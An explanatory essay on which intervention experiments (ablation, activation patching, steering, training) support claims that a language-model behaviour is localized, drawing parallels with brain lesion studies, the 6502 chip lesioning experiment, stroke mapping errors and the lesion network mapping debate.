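# What intervention evidence supports the claim that a model behavior is localized

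## What "localized" can mean, and how interventions test it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside these networks, and many of their results are localization claims. A localization claim is a claim that a behavior depends on a specified part of the network, can be controlled from that part, or is stored there. For example, published claims place factual recall in the middle layers and refusal of harmful requests in a single direction of the model's internal activity. Neurologists made the same kind of claim about the brain long before language models existed.

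*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) dates the popularity of causal methods for studying language models to 2020, when Vig and colleagues published a way to score neurons and attention heads by how much changing them alters the output. Before that, researchers mostly trained classifiers on a network's internal activity and reported what the classifiers could extract, often without checking whether the network used any of it. Knowing what the network uses matters in practice. When a model refuses a request, it may have computed something about toxicity, or it may have reacted to the mention of a demographic group. Refusals based on toxicity are much more likely to hold up on new requests.

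The trouble is that "localized" covers several different claims, and an experiment that establishes one of them can leave the others wide open.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, a vector x passes through one layer like this:

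x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The attention block consists of several heads, which move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which some papers call a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

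Each block only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the original token vector plus one term for each head and each MLP block. Deleting a head therefore only requires dropping its term. But this also changes what every later block adds, because each takes the sum so far as its input.

A layer's activations at one position form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. A direction is a line in that space, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions. A single neuron is a direction that lies along a coordinate axis. Researchers also study directions that don't lie along an axis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, not aligned with any axis.

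A researcher can test all the heads in a model one by one, but there are infinitely many directions, so finding one requires an optimization or a trained classifier. Mueller and colleagues warn that this search introduces its own confounds. With enough effort, a search may find a direction that works for reasons unrelated to the model's normal operation. A random-location control helps check for this by applying the same intervention, with the same optimization effort, to randomly chosen parts or directions.

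### Removing, copying, driving and training

Ablation removes a part's contribution, and its variants differ in what they replace it with. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over some body of text, and resampling substitutes its output on another input. The choice can change the result. Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 whatever the text. Training has fitted the later layers to that constant, so zeroing the neuron can wreck the model's output even though the neuron's output doesn't distinguish one text from another. Mean ablation would leave the model's output almost unchanged.

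*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) notes that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled unless the part's default value is 0. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for interpreting reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, because later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. If these inputs change the model's behavior, that change is an off-target effect, meaning that it arises because the intervention disturbs parts other than its target.

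Directional ablation is a finer intervention that removes only the component of an activation vector x along a chosen direction. If r is a unit vector in that direction, the intervention replaces x with x − (r·x)r.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one MLP block, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces the same block's output with the saved one, and measures how far the logits shift from "Rome" toward "Paris". This is repeated for every block. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift points to parts of the model that handle the landmark, and parts that handle English grammar do not show up. If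 the second prompt were an Italian translation of the first, the same procedure would find the parts that handle language instead. A patching result is therefore specific to the pair of prompts, or the collection of pairs, used to produce it.

Activations can be copied in either direction between the clean run, whose prompt elicits the behavior, and the corrupted run, which uses the other prompt. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test necessity, or whether the behavior fails without a given part. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test sufficiency, or whether acting on that part alone restores the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

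It is easy to read too much into sufficiency in this sense. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the completion, while denoising the head alone does not. But the neuron's clean value already depends on the head's output, because it comes from a run in which the head was operating normally. In the extreme case, copying the entire residual stream at one layer restores any behavior without localizing it.

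Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, changing x to x + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. It is analogous to stimulating a brain area with current. Steering can push activations to values that no ordinary input produces, whereas patching copies values that the network itself produced.

Training-based interventions change the weights. A researcher may update only chosen layers and see whether the model learns the behavior, or freeze those layers and see whether it still learns it. Other designs route updates from one kind of data into one region of the network, or delete a region and measure how much retraining brings the behavior back.

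### Five claims in one word

The claim "honesty is localized in layer 14" might mean that an observer can read the relevant information there. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the layer's activations whether a statement is honest. A successful probe shows that the information is present in recoverable form, but not that anything downstream uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difference with a case from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity in broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize.

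The sentence might also mean that an operator can change the behavior by intervening at layer 14. Steering and denoising are the natural tests. Success shows that the intervention works, but not that the model normally produces the behavior the same way.

Or it might mean that honesty needs layer 14, which experimenters can test by ablation or noising. They also have to check that the intervention is selective, meaning that it changes the target behavior and leaves other behaviors nearly unchanged. Removing the upper half of a model's layers, for example, would abolish honesty along with everything else the model does. Neurologists ask for stronger evidence called a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one function but not another, and damage to a second area does the reverse.

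The claim that honesty needs only layer 14 is much stronger, and testing it means disabling everything else and checking whether the behavior survives. Research on circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular tasks, has terms for the two parts of this test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's output on its own, and complete if it includes all the important paths, so that removing it ruins performance. A circuit can be perfectly faithful even if the network contains an equally good copy elsewhere.

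The last reading is that layer 14's weights store honesty. If a small edit to those weights makes the model lie, that shows only that editing this region can change the behavior. Editing other regions may work equally well, and the only way to know is to try them with the same optimizer, number of trainable weights and checks for side effects.

Localization is *representational* when a small set of units is enough to read out the information, *causal* when interventions on a small set of units change the behavior, and *editable* when an update confined to a small region of the weights changes the behavior without affecting others. Evidence for one kind does not establish the others. Researchers have directly compared causal and editable sites, mostly for factual knowledge, but hardly anyone has compared representational and editable ones.

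Whether a site is small also depends on what one counts. A single direction is the smallest possible site if one counts directions, but it may have a nonzero coordinate on every neuron in its layer. The same behavior can therefore be correctly described as localized in terms of directions and distributed in terms of neurons.

### Three units and a threshold

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, even in a network small enough to check by hand. One such network has three internal units, *a*, *b* and *c*, and its output fires whenever *a* + *b* + *c* is at least 1. On trigger inputs, *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. On all other inputs, each unit is 0. The behavior to localize is firing on trigger inputs and not on others.

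| Intervention | Sum on triggers | Sum on other inputs | When the output fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | on triggers only |
| Set *a* to 0 | 1 | 0 | on triggers only |
| Set *a* and *b* to 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Set *c* to 0 | 2 | 0 | on triggers only |
| Copy *a* from a trigger run into every run | 2 | 1 | always |
| Copy *c* from a trigger run into every run | 2 | 0 | on triggers only |
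| Set *c* to 1 | 3 | 1 | always |

Removing *a* and *b* together abolishes the behavior, but removing either one alone has no effect, because the sum on triggers only drops from 2 to 1, which is still enough. A researcher who ablated only one unit at a time would wrongly report that no unit matters, or that the behavior is spread thinly over the whole network.

Mueller calls this situation overdetermination and traces the difficulty to the idea of causation behind most interventions. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account, an effect depends on a cause if the effect occurs with the cause and would not occur without it. The output depends on neither *a* nor *b* by that test, although they alone produce it. Real networks can also show compensation, in which one part takes over only after another has failed.

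The effect of mean ablation depends on p, the fraction of inputs that are triggers. *a* and *b* each average p, so replacing both with their means makes the sum 2p on every input. With p = 0.1 the sum is 0.2 and the output never fires, while with p = 0.5 the sum is exactly 1 and the output fires on every input. In both cases the output no longer distinguishes triggers from other inputs, but measuring only how often it fires on triggers would show a total loss in the first case and no effect in the second. The metric also matters for single ablations, where recording the sum instead of whether the output fires would have shown the contribution of *a*.

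Units *a* and *b* form what Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate. Denoising detects both units, because copying either unit's value of 1 into a run on an ordinary input makes the output fire. Noising detects neither. If the threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the pair becomes an AND gate. Noising either unit then stops the output from firing, while denoising only one has no effect.

Chen and colleagues use this contrast to classify connections, searching for a circuit with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates, where each input contributes its own share. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function. Most published circuit searches use noising alone, so they are apt to miss redundant parts.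 *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adopts the same combination of noising and denoising. Ablating every combination of parts instead is infeasible at scale, since even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 2^144 subsets.

Setting *c* to 1 makes the output fire on every input, so steering with *c* controls the behavior exactly as well as steering with *a*. Yet *c* is 0 on every input the network ever receives. A probe on *c* therefore has no signal to detect, and ablating *c* changes nothing. Patching *c* from one run into another also changes nothing, because its value is 0 in both. Only an intervention that supplies a value from outside these runs can reveal its effect. Successful steering alone therefore doesn't show whether the vector acts on something like *a* or something like *c*.

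Training can mislead in the same way. If we delete *a* and *b* and train only the weights feeding *c*, *c* may well learn to respond to triggers, provided the relevant information reaches it. That would show what *c* can learn, even though *c* played no part in the original behavior.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The first, association, is about whether A and B go together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether B would have turned out differently in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this ladder to interpretability, with refusal as their running example.

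A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations provides evidence of association. It shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. Overwriting the activations is an intervention, and if the refusal rate changes, it shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Intervening at other sites might work equally well, and the effect might disappear on a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal.

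The counterfactual rung concerns a single event. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a certain prompt, what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt? Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable in question, and recompute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the middle step, and that it identifies a sufficient handle for controlling the behavior but not *the* mechanism. Similarly, steering with an honesty vector shows that the vector can control honesty. Before claiming that the model represents honesty along that vector, they would want to see that the vector transfers to other kinds of text, affects honesty specifically, and combines predictably with other interventions.

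The *Position* paper may be too strict about necessity. It puts necessity on the top rung because necessity concerns what would have happened without the part, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a direct test of it. Neural networks are unusually well suited to such tests because, as Mueller (also a coauthor of the *Position* paper) observed in 2024, a network's computation graph fully explains how an input becomes an output. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical, which settles what would have happened under that replacement value. It does not settle what would have happened if the model had lacked the concept of refusal, because nobody has specified which change in the activations that would be. Necessity therefore seems testable as long as the claim is about a specified replacement value and specified prompts.

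Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of papers with their evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had a language model place each claim on the ladder twice, once for its method and once for its wording. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) were on a higher rung for wording than for method, 76 of them by one rung and 23 by two. Typically, these claims described a patching result with a verb like "encodes" or a phrase like "the circuit". The figure is uncertain because reclassifying 12 cases that rest on conventional phrasing lowers it to 47%, and seven models that repeated the exercise agreed only moderately. "The circuit" may also mean only "the circuit we found". Joshi and colleagues treat the number as a measure of how easily readers could be misled, and warn against taking it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

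An intervention that meets all these requirements may still not show what the part does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behavior, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. Removing parts with different roles can have the same effect. For example, if removing an attention head stops a model from refusing, the head might detect that the request is harmful, or it might only carry the result of an earlier detector to the position where the answer begins.

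Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the hypothesized operation beforehand and use it to predict where and when the effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should not. One tool for testing such predictions is path patching, which lets a patched value reach only one chosen later part of the model. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, part A may affect the output through part B, or A may affect the output directly while B only boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these arrangements, but path patching can, because only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

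An effect at each step of a chain also doesn't guarantee an effect from start to finish. Mueller uses an example from the philosophy of causation in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of the ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller expects this to be the norm in neural networks, where many neurons feed into each later one. A researcher who has shown that A affects B and that B affects the output still has to test whether A affects the output.

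### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Inferring localization from an intervention always requires assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a different paper from Joshi and colleagues', lists three for activation patching: the targeted parts account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric reflects the property of interest. The three-unit network can violate each of them. A study that names only *a* misses *b*, driving *c* opens a pathway that no input uses, and the firing rate on triggers can look normal even when the output also fires on everything else.

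Lin and Liu then checked how often papers state such assumptions. A single coder examined ten hand-picked papers, including some of the best-known in the field, on circuits, patching, probing, causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) and sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break activations into more interpretable features). None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims; six discussed them in part and four not at all. None reported a test that could have falsified an assumption, although three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers offered a validation metric, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions the inference requires. Three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the metric and the assumptions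 separate.

A second audit, of 30 papers with two coders, also found no dedicated section, but it is weaker evidence than the smaller audit, whose coder searched the main texts. The two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether the body of a paper contains such a section. They also agreed poorly on what counts as partial disclosure (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.26), and the number of papers that let a metric stand in for assumptions ranges from 19 to 26 depending on how Lin and Liu resolve the disagreements. The smaller audit's ten hand-picked papers show that prominent work in several branches of the field leaves its assumptions unstated, but they are too few to estimate how common the omission is.

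## Brain lesions: what a deficit shows about the damaged area

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca met a patient named Leborgne, who had lost almost all speech and answered most questions with the syllable "tan", though he seemed to understand others. Leborgne died within days, and at the autopsy Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe. He inferred that speech production depends on that part of the brain. More patients with similar damage and deficits strengthened the case, and neurologists still call the region Broca's area.

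The inference has the same form as one from an ablation. But disease, rather than an experimenter, determined what was damaged, and Broca described only the brain's surface because he wanted to preserve the brain. When Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned it in 2007, they found that the damage reached deep into the white matter, the fibers that connect distant areas. Leborgne may have lost his speech as much from severed connections as from the loss of what is now called Broca's area.

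In experiments published in 1929, the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed pieces of cortex of different sizes from different places in rats' brains and counted the rats' errors in mazes. Errors rose with the amount of cortex removed, but its location made little difference. Lashley called this mass action, and used "equipotentiality" to mean the ability of any remaining part of a region to perform the function of the whole region.

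A maze is a poor test of whether functions are localized, so Lashley's results may not contradict Broca's. A rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell or the memory of its own turns. If each of these depended on a different patch of cortex, a small lesion anywhere would deprive the rat of one source of information and a large lesion would deprive it of several, so errors would still increase with lesion size. Critics raised this objection soon after Lashley published, and it applies whenever a complex task is measured by a single score.

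### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists therefore compare at least two tasks. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, define a single dissociation as a case in which a lesion disrupts one function and spares another. In a double dissociation, a lesion elsewhere also disrupts the second function and spares the first.

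The standard example compares two patients with different memory deficits. After surgeons removed much of both medial temporal lobes from the patient H.M. in 1953, he could repeat a string of digits normally but could hardly form new lasting memories. That alone might only show that forming lasting memories is harder, so any brain damage would impair it first. Around 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied K.F., who had damage in a different place. He could repeat only one or two digits but learned word lists normally. If forming lasting memories were just the harder task, K.F. should have failed at it too.

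Inferring two memory systems in two places from this pattern requires several assumptions. The lesions must be confined to the areas named, the tasks must measure the functions named, and the patients' brains must have been organized alike before the injury. The rest of each brain must also still work as it did before. In 1994, the neuropsychologist Martha Farah called this last requirement the locality assumption and argued that it is often false because brain areas continually influence one another.

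One of her examples was a network she built with James McClelland to explain why some patients lose their knowledge of living things. The network had one group of units for how things look and another for what they do, but no group for living things. Damage to the visual units impaired knowledge of living things, which people know largely by appearance. It also impaired knowledge of what living things do, because the intact units for that knowledge had relied on input from the visual ones. Damage to the other group impaired knowledge of artifacts more than knowledge of living things. A neurologist who saw one patient with each deficit might well have concluded that the brain has one store for living things and another for artifacts.

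David Plaut reported a similar result in 1995 from a network that reads words by way of their meanings. One set of connections runs from letters to meaning. Another, the clean-up pathway, runs from the meaning units back to themselves and corrects imprecise patterns. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more, because they have richer meanings and depend more on clean-up. Plaut also made many random lesions of equal size at the same site and found that their effects varied widely. Researchers who publish only the most striking single-patient cases could therefore report a dissociation that is mostly due to chance.

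Malcolm Young, Claus Hilgetag and Jack Scannell argued in 2000 that connections between brain areas complicate what a deficit shows about the damaged one. Zavaglia and colleagues, including Hilgetag, warn that a deficit may show only that the damaged region contributes to a hierarchy of interdependent functions. Their most striking evidence is the Sprague effect. A cat with damage to the visual cortex on one side loses some of its vision, and a second lesion, in the superior colliculus on the other side, can partly restore it. Because the cat can regain some of the lost abilities without the damaged cortex, that cortex isn't necessary for them, although the first lesion alone would suggest that it was. Part of the deficit must have come from how the intact colliculus affected the rest of the damaged brain.

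Defenders of double dissociation have two good replies. In 1995, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater damaged networks trained on two kinds of task and found that double dissociations in networks without specialization were artifacts of small size. Once enough units shared the processing, only single dissociations remained. In 2003, Max Coltheart and Martin Davies argued that critics were demanding proof, which data cannot provide for any theory, and that separate systems may still be the best explanation of a double dissociation.

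The two lesion sites in Plaut's network did function differently, so the double dissociation correctly revealed a difference between them. But it would have been wrong to name each site after the words affected by damaging it. A double dissociation is good evidence that two parts contribute differently to two tasks, but weak evidence that either part is dedicated to its task.

### Removing transistors from a game console

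Nobody knows the true division of labor in a brain, so lesion studies can't be checked against it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by lesioning a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors. They then removed each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether each game still started.

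Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these were necessary for only one game, but that alone does not show that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, for example.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program may use. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is presumably part of a circuit that the other two games don't use in the same way, and a fourth game might need it as well. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs make a perfect double dissociation, even though the games are programs stored outside the chip and no part of the chip is dedicated to either one.

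The lesion results correctly show that Donkey Kong needs that transistor to start, but they cover only three games and one measure of success. The error comes from inferring the transistor's function from the tasks the experimenters happened to try. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, so that the behavior exercised only one kind of computation. A finer measure might also have helped, since checking only whether a game starts misses any fault that leaves it running badly.

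In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objects that brains and chips differ too much for the comparison, because brains rewire themselves with experience and have many circuits that can take over when others fail. These differences are real, but most of them make lesions harder to interpret in a brain. Redundancy can hide the role of a damaged part, and it does not prevent the false labels that lesioning the chip produced.

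### Strokes follow the arteries

A further problem with human lesion studies is that, unlike the chip experiment, they do not remove one part at a time. Most of these studies use stroke patients, and a stroke destroys the tissue that the blocked artery supplied. Neighboring areas supplied by the same artery tend to die together, whether or not their functions are related.

The standard method divides brain scans into small cubes called voxels and tests, for each voxel separately, whether patients with damage there have the deficit more often than patients without it. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) explains how this can identify the wrong area. Suppose damage to either half of area A causes a deficit and damage to area B does not. Ten patients have lost the front half of A together with B, ten have lost the back half of A together with B,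 and twenty have damage elsewhere. The first twenty all have the deficit. All of them have damage to B, but only ten have damage to any given point in A, so the test links the deficit more strongly to B than to A.

Mah and colleagues measured the size of such errors by simulating deficits in patients with real lesions. They took scans of 581 stroke patients, chose one voxel as the assumed location of a function, and labeled a patient impaired if the lesion covered that voxel. Then they ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the true voxel to the center of the region it identified. Across 90,469 voxels, the average error was 15.7 mm, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors ran along the branches of the arteries. Adding patients does not remove them, and a replication will reproduce them, because new strokes follow the same arteries.

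A function that needs only one voxel is unrealistic, so they repeated the exercise with Brodmann areas, the numbered regions into which anatomists divide the cortex. This time, a patient had a 90% chance of a deficit if the lesion covered at least a fifth of the chosen area. The average error was 15.9 mm.

Patients with visuospatial neglect ignore one side of space. Some researchers had traced the condition to Brodmann areas 39 and 44, and others to the superior temporal gyrus, which lies between them. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that follows damage to either 39 or 44, and the standard analysis placed it mostly outside both, in the superior temporal gyrus. The lesion evidence for the gyrus is therefore what one would expect if 39 and 44 were the true sites, though the simulation doesn't prove that they are.

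As a remedy, Mah and colleagues propose analyzing all voxels together. They trained a linear support vector machine to predict the simulated deficit from the whole pattern of damage, then checked which voxels it weighted most. It detected 80% of impaired patients, correctly classified 97% of the others as unimpaired, and gave its largest weights to the two areas that defined the simulated deficit. But such models need hundreds or thousands of patients, and if damage to an irrelevant area predicts the deficit better than any other pattern of damage, no analysis of the same data can identify the areas that matter.

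### Dividing the credit among several parts

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, are another way to analyze many lesions together. The game is to divide a group's earnings fairly among members who contributed unequally. For lesions, the members are brain areas and the earnings are the performance v(S) that remains when only the areas in a set S are intact. The contribution of area i to the set is

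Δ_i(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

This number depends on which other areas are already in S. The Shapley value therefore averages it over all n! orders in which one could add the n areas to an empty brain:

γ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R Δ_i(S_i(R))

Here R is one of the orders and S_i(R) is the set of areas that come before i in it.

The network of *a*, *b* and *c*, which fires when the three units sum to at least 1, makes a small example. Let performance be 1 if the network still fires on triggers and stays silent otherwise, and 0 if it does not. Then v(S) is 1 whenever S contains *a* or *b*. In each order, the whole credit goes to whichever of these two comes first:

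| Order | Credit goes to |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | *a* |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *a* |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | *b* |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | *b* |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* |

The values are one half for *a*, one half for *b* and zero for *c*. Removing one unit at a time would have given zero for all three. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) lists the axioms behind the method, which give the same values without any counting: interchangeable parts must get equal values, a part that never contributes must get zero, and the values must add up to the performance of the intact system.

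Shapley values still can't distinguish two backups from two parts that are both needed. If the threshold rises from 1 to 2, the network needs both *a* and *b*, and the credit goes to whichever is added second, so the values are again one half, one half and zero. We can distinguish the two cases by taking the performance with both parts and subtracting the performance with only *a* and the performance with only *b*. This gives −1 for backups and +1 when both are needed. *c* also gets zero in either case, although driving it can make the output fire, because the method only removes parts.

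Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single lesions with Shapley values on a small network that an evolutionary algorithm had trained to play Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. When they removed neurons one at a time, neuron 0 seemed to hardly matter. But when they cut connections one at a time, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself hurt performance severely, and more than any other cut. Perhaps without its self-connection the neuron sends harmful signals, which stop when the whole neuron is removed. Shapley values, which they estimated from 1,000 random orders, ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons and attributed its importance to the same self-connection.

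Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results, but they use the Shapley ranking as the standard, and the network has no independently known division of labor to check that ranking against. The more convincing part of their case is the contradiction between the neuron and its own connection, which does not depend on such a standard.

Calculating Shapley values requires a performance score for every combination of damaged and intact regions, and patients supply far fewer combinations than that. Zavaglia and colleagues had 148 stroke patients and divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 2^8 = 256 combinations per hemisphere. They had only 77 patterns of damage for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right, so they trained a model to predict performance for every combination. With 41 regions, there would be about 2.2 trillion combinations. Shapley values calculated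 from patients therefore depend partly on the model used to predict performance for the missing combinations.

In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) tested lesion inference on simulated functions whose locations were known. They used the same 581 strokes as Mah and colleagues, divided the cortex into 41 Brodmann areas, and made each function depend on one or two of them. Two of their methods treat each area separately; one correlates damage in an area with performance, and the other compares patients with and without damage there. The two multi-region methods are Shapley values and a measure of how much worse a trained model predicts performance without data on an area.

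The first number in each table cell is accuracy, the percentage of areas that the method correctly classified as involved or uninvolved. The second is misplaced credit, the contribution, in percent, that the method assigned to uninvolved areas.

| Method | One area | Both of two areas needed | Either of two areas enough | Performance is the average of two areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 33 / 92 | 22 / 90 | 39 / 91 | 19 / 89 |
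| Group comparison | 48 / 88 | 35 / 86 | 47 / 86 | 33 / 87 |
| Loss of prediction | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 1 | 52 / 9 |
| Shapley values | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 12 | 64 / 19 |

The single-region methods nearly always found the true areas, but they failed because they also implicated many others, mostly in the same artery's territory. With one true area, the group comparison wrongly implicated about half of the other 40. Correcting this comparison for each patient's total lesion size raised its accuracy from 48% to 71%.

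The multi-region methods have weaker results in the last column. When performance declined gradually with damage to two areas, they also implicated many uninvolved areas, though they gave these little weight. For areas 39 and 44, the pair from the neglect controversy, loss of prediction was 26% accurate and Shapley values 33%, against 29% for the group comparison. In the simulations where either of two areas was enough, a 10% rate of random exceptions also raised the credit misplaced by loss of prediction from 1% to 95%, and by Shapley values from 12% to 23%.

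Zavaglia and colleagues also trained each multi-region method in two or three ways and kept the most accurate result. If they judged accuracy by the known answer, as they do elsewhere in the study, a clinician could not make the same choice, because the answer would be unknown. They cite other comparisons that are less favorable to multi-region methods. Ivanova and colleagues tested five single-region and eight multi-region methods and found that none was clearly best, and Sperber and colleagues found that one multi-region method also shifts its results along the arteries. It seems safe to say that testing areas separately produces many false positives on stroke data. Whether a particular multi-region method fixes this depends on how the areas combine, which researchers are usually trying to find out.

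### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Lesions in quite different places sometimes produce the same symptom. Since 2015, researchers have tried to explain such cases with lesion network mapping, a search for a network that the lesions have in common. For each patient, they look up which other regions normally fluctuate in activity together with the damaged spot. They use a connectome, a table of functional connections averaged over about 1,000 healthy people, rather than the patient's own connections. They then look for regions that most of the lesions are connected to.

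More than 200 studies have used lesion network mapping, for conditions from addiction to migraine, and some clinical trials use the resulting maps to choose where to stimulate the brain. In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that many of these maps are nearly identical. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex appeared in as many as 74% of the networks they examined.

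Their explanation is a short piece of algebra. Let C be the connectome, with one row and one column for each brain region, and let M be a matrix with one row per patient that marks the damaged regions. Leaving aside thresholds and scaling, the map is

map = Σ(M × C)

where the sum runs over patients. Multiplying by M merely selects rows of C, and the sum adds them up. If the lesions are spread so widely that every region occurs once, M is the identity matrix and the map is the sum of all the rows. That sum gives each region's total connectivity in healthy people, and it would be the same for any disorder.

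Real studies have far fewer lesions, but Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that maps from 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number, already correlate with total connectivity at above 0.62. They also took the lesions from a study of disrupted agency (the sense of controlling one's own actions) and placed them at random 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original. Lesions clustered in one place give a different map, but it mainly shows the normal connections of that place. Of 102 published networks, 78 showed a significant trace of total connectivity.

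Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, prominent users of the method, which Fox helped develop, answered that they had long known about this overlap and had ways to correct for it. According to *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), they reanalyzed their data with statisticians and concluded that the maps do differ between conditions. Their main defense is the specificity test, which compares a condition's map with maps from lesions that cause other symptoms. If all maps share a pattern, the comparison should cancel it. Siddiqi says the critics did not apply such tests.

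Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that a large pool of lesions from other disorders is close to a random sample of the brain, so its map again shows total connectivity. The specificity test then compares the condition with that pattern, and a set of lesions can pass just because it is somewhat clustered. They simulated sets of lesions with no associated symptoms. When the lesions overlapped fairly slightly, 64% of the sets passed both this test and the usual check for shared connections, and 97% did when they overlapped more. This is a serious problem for a specificity test against a mixed pool, but less of one for a comparison with one closely matched condition, which Aaron Boes, another of the method's developers, recommends in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* (January 2026).

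The other proposed repair is to use a null model. Researchers place artificial lesions at random many times, make a map each time, and keep only the features of the real map that rarely occur in the random ones. Van den Heuvel and colleagues tried this with 78 maps, and 70 failed even a lenient criterion. They also object to the method itself, because random lesions keep producing similar maps and so the null distribution does not cover a meaningful range of alternatives. This objection seems mistaken. If random lesions nearly always give the same pattern, that pattern is the right baseline, and a real departure from it should be easier to detect.

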